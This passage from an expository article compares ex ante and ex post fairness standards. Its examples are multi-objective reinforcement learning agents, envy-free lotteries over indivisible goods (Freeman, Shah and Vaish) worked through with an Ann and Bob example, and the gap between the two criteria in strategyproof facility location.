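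| Trained on | Taxi, ESR | Taxi, SER | Maze, ESR | Maze, SER | Maze, total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 1.20 | 1.13 | 6.79 | 10.15 | 86 |
| Halfway objective | 0.19 | 1.75 | 4.72 | 11.14 | 120 |
| SER | 0.11 | 1.80 | −0.19 | 12.81 | 214 |

In the maze, the ESR agent earned 60 per cent less in total than the SER agent because it balanced the goals within every run. The halfway agent fell between the two. In the taxi world, it was much closer to the SER agent on both scores, so a halfway formula doesn't always produce halfway behaviour.

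Agents trained on the halfway objective also scored only slightly higher on it than agents trained on ESR. In the taxi world, the scores were −0.788 and −0.797. In the maze, where the ESR agent was trained with a simpler algorithm, they were 12.04 and 12.03. Very different policies can therefore score almost the same on a compromise objective, so the score is a weak guide for choosing between them.

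The framework also covers objectives unrelated to priority. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, Kim and colleagues used a convex F, which rewards large returns disproportionately, and the robot moved in only one direction. When they added a concave G, it moved in one direction in 67 per cent of runs and the other in 33 per cent.

### Guarantees before and after the draw

A designer can require a lottery to meet one standard before the draw and another afterwards, instead of combining two scores. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, do this for indivisible goods. A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's share above their own. No division of a single good can achieve this when two people want it, so they use a weaker standard for results, envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that any envy disappear if we remove one good from the other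 person's share. They prove that there is always a lottery that is envy-free in expectation and envy-free up to one good in every result, provided that a share's value is the sum of its goods' values.

The algorithm works in rounds. In each round, people "eat" their favourite remaining good at equal speed until each has eaten the equivalent of one good. The fraction of a good that a person has eaten becomes their probability of receiving it. A draw then gives each person one whole good, and the next round begins with the goods that are left.

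Suppose Ann values a bicycle at 8, a camera at 4, a radio at 2 and a book at 1. Bob's values are the same, except that he values the radio at 4 and the camera at 2. In the first round, each eats half of the bicycle, then Ann eats half of the camera and Bob eats half of the radio. A draw then gives either Ann the bicycle and Bob the radio, or Ann the camera and Bob the bicycle. In the second round, both want the same remaining good, so another draw determines who gets it. The four possible results are equally likely.

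| Ann gets | Bob gets | Values (Ann, Bob) | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, book | Camera, radio | (9, 6) | 5.45 |
| Bicycle, camera | Radio, book | (12, 5) | 5.70 |
| Camera, radio | Bicycle, book | (6, 9) | 5.45 |
| Camera, book | Bicycle, radio | (5, 12) | 5.70 |

Each person expects 8 from their own share and values the other's at 7, so neither envies the other beforehand. If one person envies the other afterwards, removing the bicycle from the other's share ends the envy.

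The lottery scores 5.66 ex ante and 5.57 ex post. A fair coin toss between the second and fourth results scores higher, at 5.83 ex ante and 5.70 ex post. It meets both guarantees, gives each person an expectation of 8.5, and is the best policy under both prioritarian rules. It does better because Ann always gets the camera and Bob always gets the radio. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can be inefficient in this way. The ex post rule with the ex ante tie-breaker would select the better lottery.

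Freeman and colleagues use an example with two goods to prove that efficiency isn't always compatible with the guarantees. Ann values the goods at 1 and 2, and Bob values them at 1 and 3. Envy-freeness up to one good requires each person to get one good. If Ann gets the second good, she has 2 and Bob has 1. Giving Ann the first good and half of the second would still leave her with 2, but Bob would have 1.5. If efficiency rules out allocations that can be improved by splitting goods, Bob must therefore get the second good every time. Ann then always gets 1, which is less than half of her total of 3, so no lottery that meets both requirements can also give everyone a proportional share in expectation.

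The prioritarian rules disagree here too. If we use the square root and the two people's values are comparable, the ex post rule also gives Bob the second good every time. The ex ante rule gives Ann both goods and Bob nothing in one run out of ten.

A planner who checks only that each possible result is efficient can still choose an inefficient lottery. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) gives an example in which five people each approve of some of four options, and no option could replace another without disappointing someone. A fair coin toss between two of the options gives four people a 50% chance of an outcome they approve of and the fifth person no chance, while a toss between the other two gives all five a 50% chance.

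In Diamond's case, the guarantees of Freeman and colleagues require a fair toss. They allow either result, because removing the only good would end all envy. They don't constrain Alice's gamble, since she has nobody to envy. If the planner has to satisfy the guarantee in expectation only once, before the draw, she can hand over the treat afterwards without giving Benjamin a second toss. If she has to satisfy it again at every step, she must keep tossing.

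These guarantees also have a different purpose from priority. Envy-freeness compares shares by each person's own values, so it doesn't require a common scale of well-being, and it doesn't take into account who was badly off to begin with.

### A measured gap

In *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) measure how much it can matter whether the expectation is taken before or after finding the worst-off person. People report where they live, a mechanism chooses a site for one facility, and each person's loss is their distance from it. The mechanism must ensure that no one can reduce their expected distance by giving a false location. The ex ante criterion is the highest expected distance of any person. The ex post criterion is the distance of whoever ends up farthest away, averaged over the mechanism's random draws, so it isn't a guarantee for every draw.

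If Ann lives at −1 and Bob at 1, a facility at the midpoint is 1 away from both. But an agent that always chose the midpoint would give Bob an incentive to claim that he lived at 3, since that would move the facility to his home. Tossing a coin to choose between the leftmost and rightmost reported homes removes this incentive. Each person's expected distance is still 1, so the policy is optimal ex ante. It is worse ex post, because someone always ends up 2 away, twice as far as the midpoint would be.

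The next table compares the best achievable guarantees. Each figure is the largest possible ratio of a mechanism's cost to the lowest cost possible with honest reports.

| Where people live | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| On a line | 1 | 1.5 |
| On a plane | Between 1.09 and 1.598 | Between 1.605 and 2 |
| In a space with many dimensions | Approaches 2 | Approaches 2 |

Always building at the same person's reported home guarantees a ratio of 2. Randomising improves on this under both criteria on a line and under the ex ante criterion on a plane, but the advantage disappears as the number of dimensions grows. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that the criteria differ on a plane. The proven difference is small (1.598 against 1.605), but the true one may be larger.

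The gap comes from the need to prevent lying. If everyone reported honestly, the centre of the smallest circle containing everyone's home would be best under both criteria. The figures also concern only the person with the greatest distance. A prioritarian sum counts everyone's distance, so its gap could be larger or smaller.
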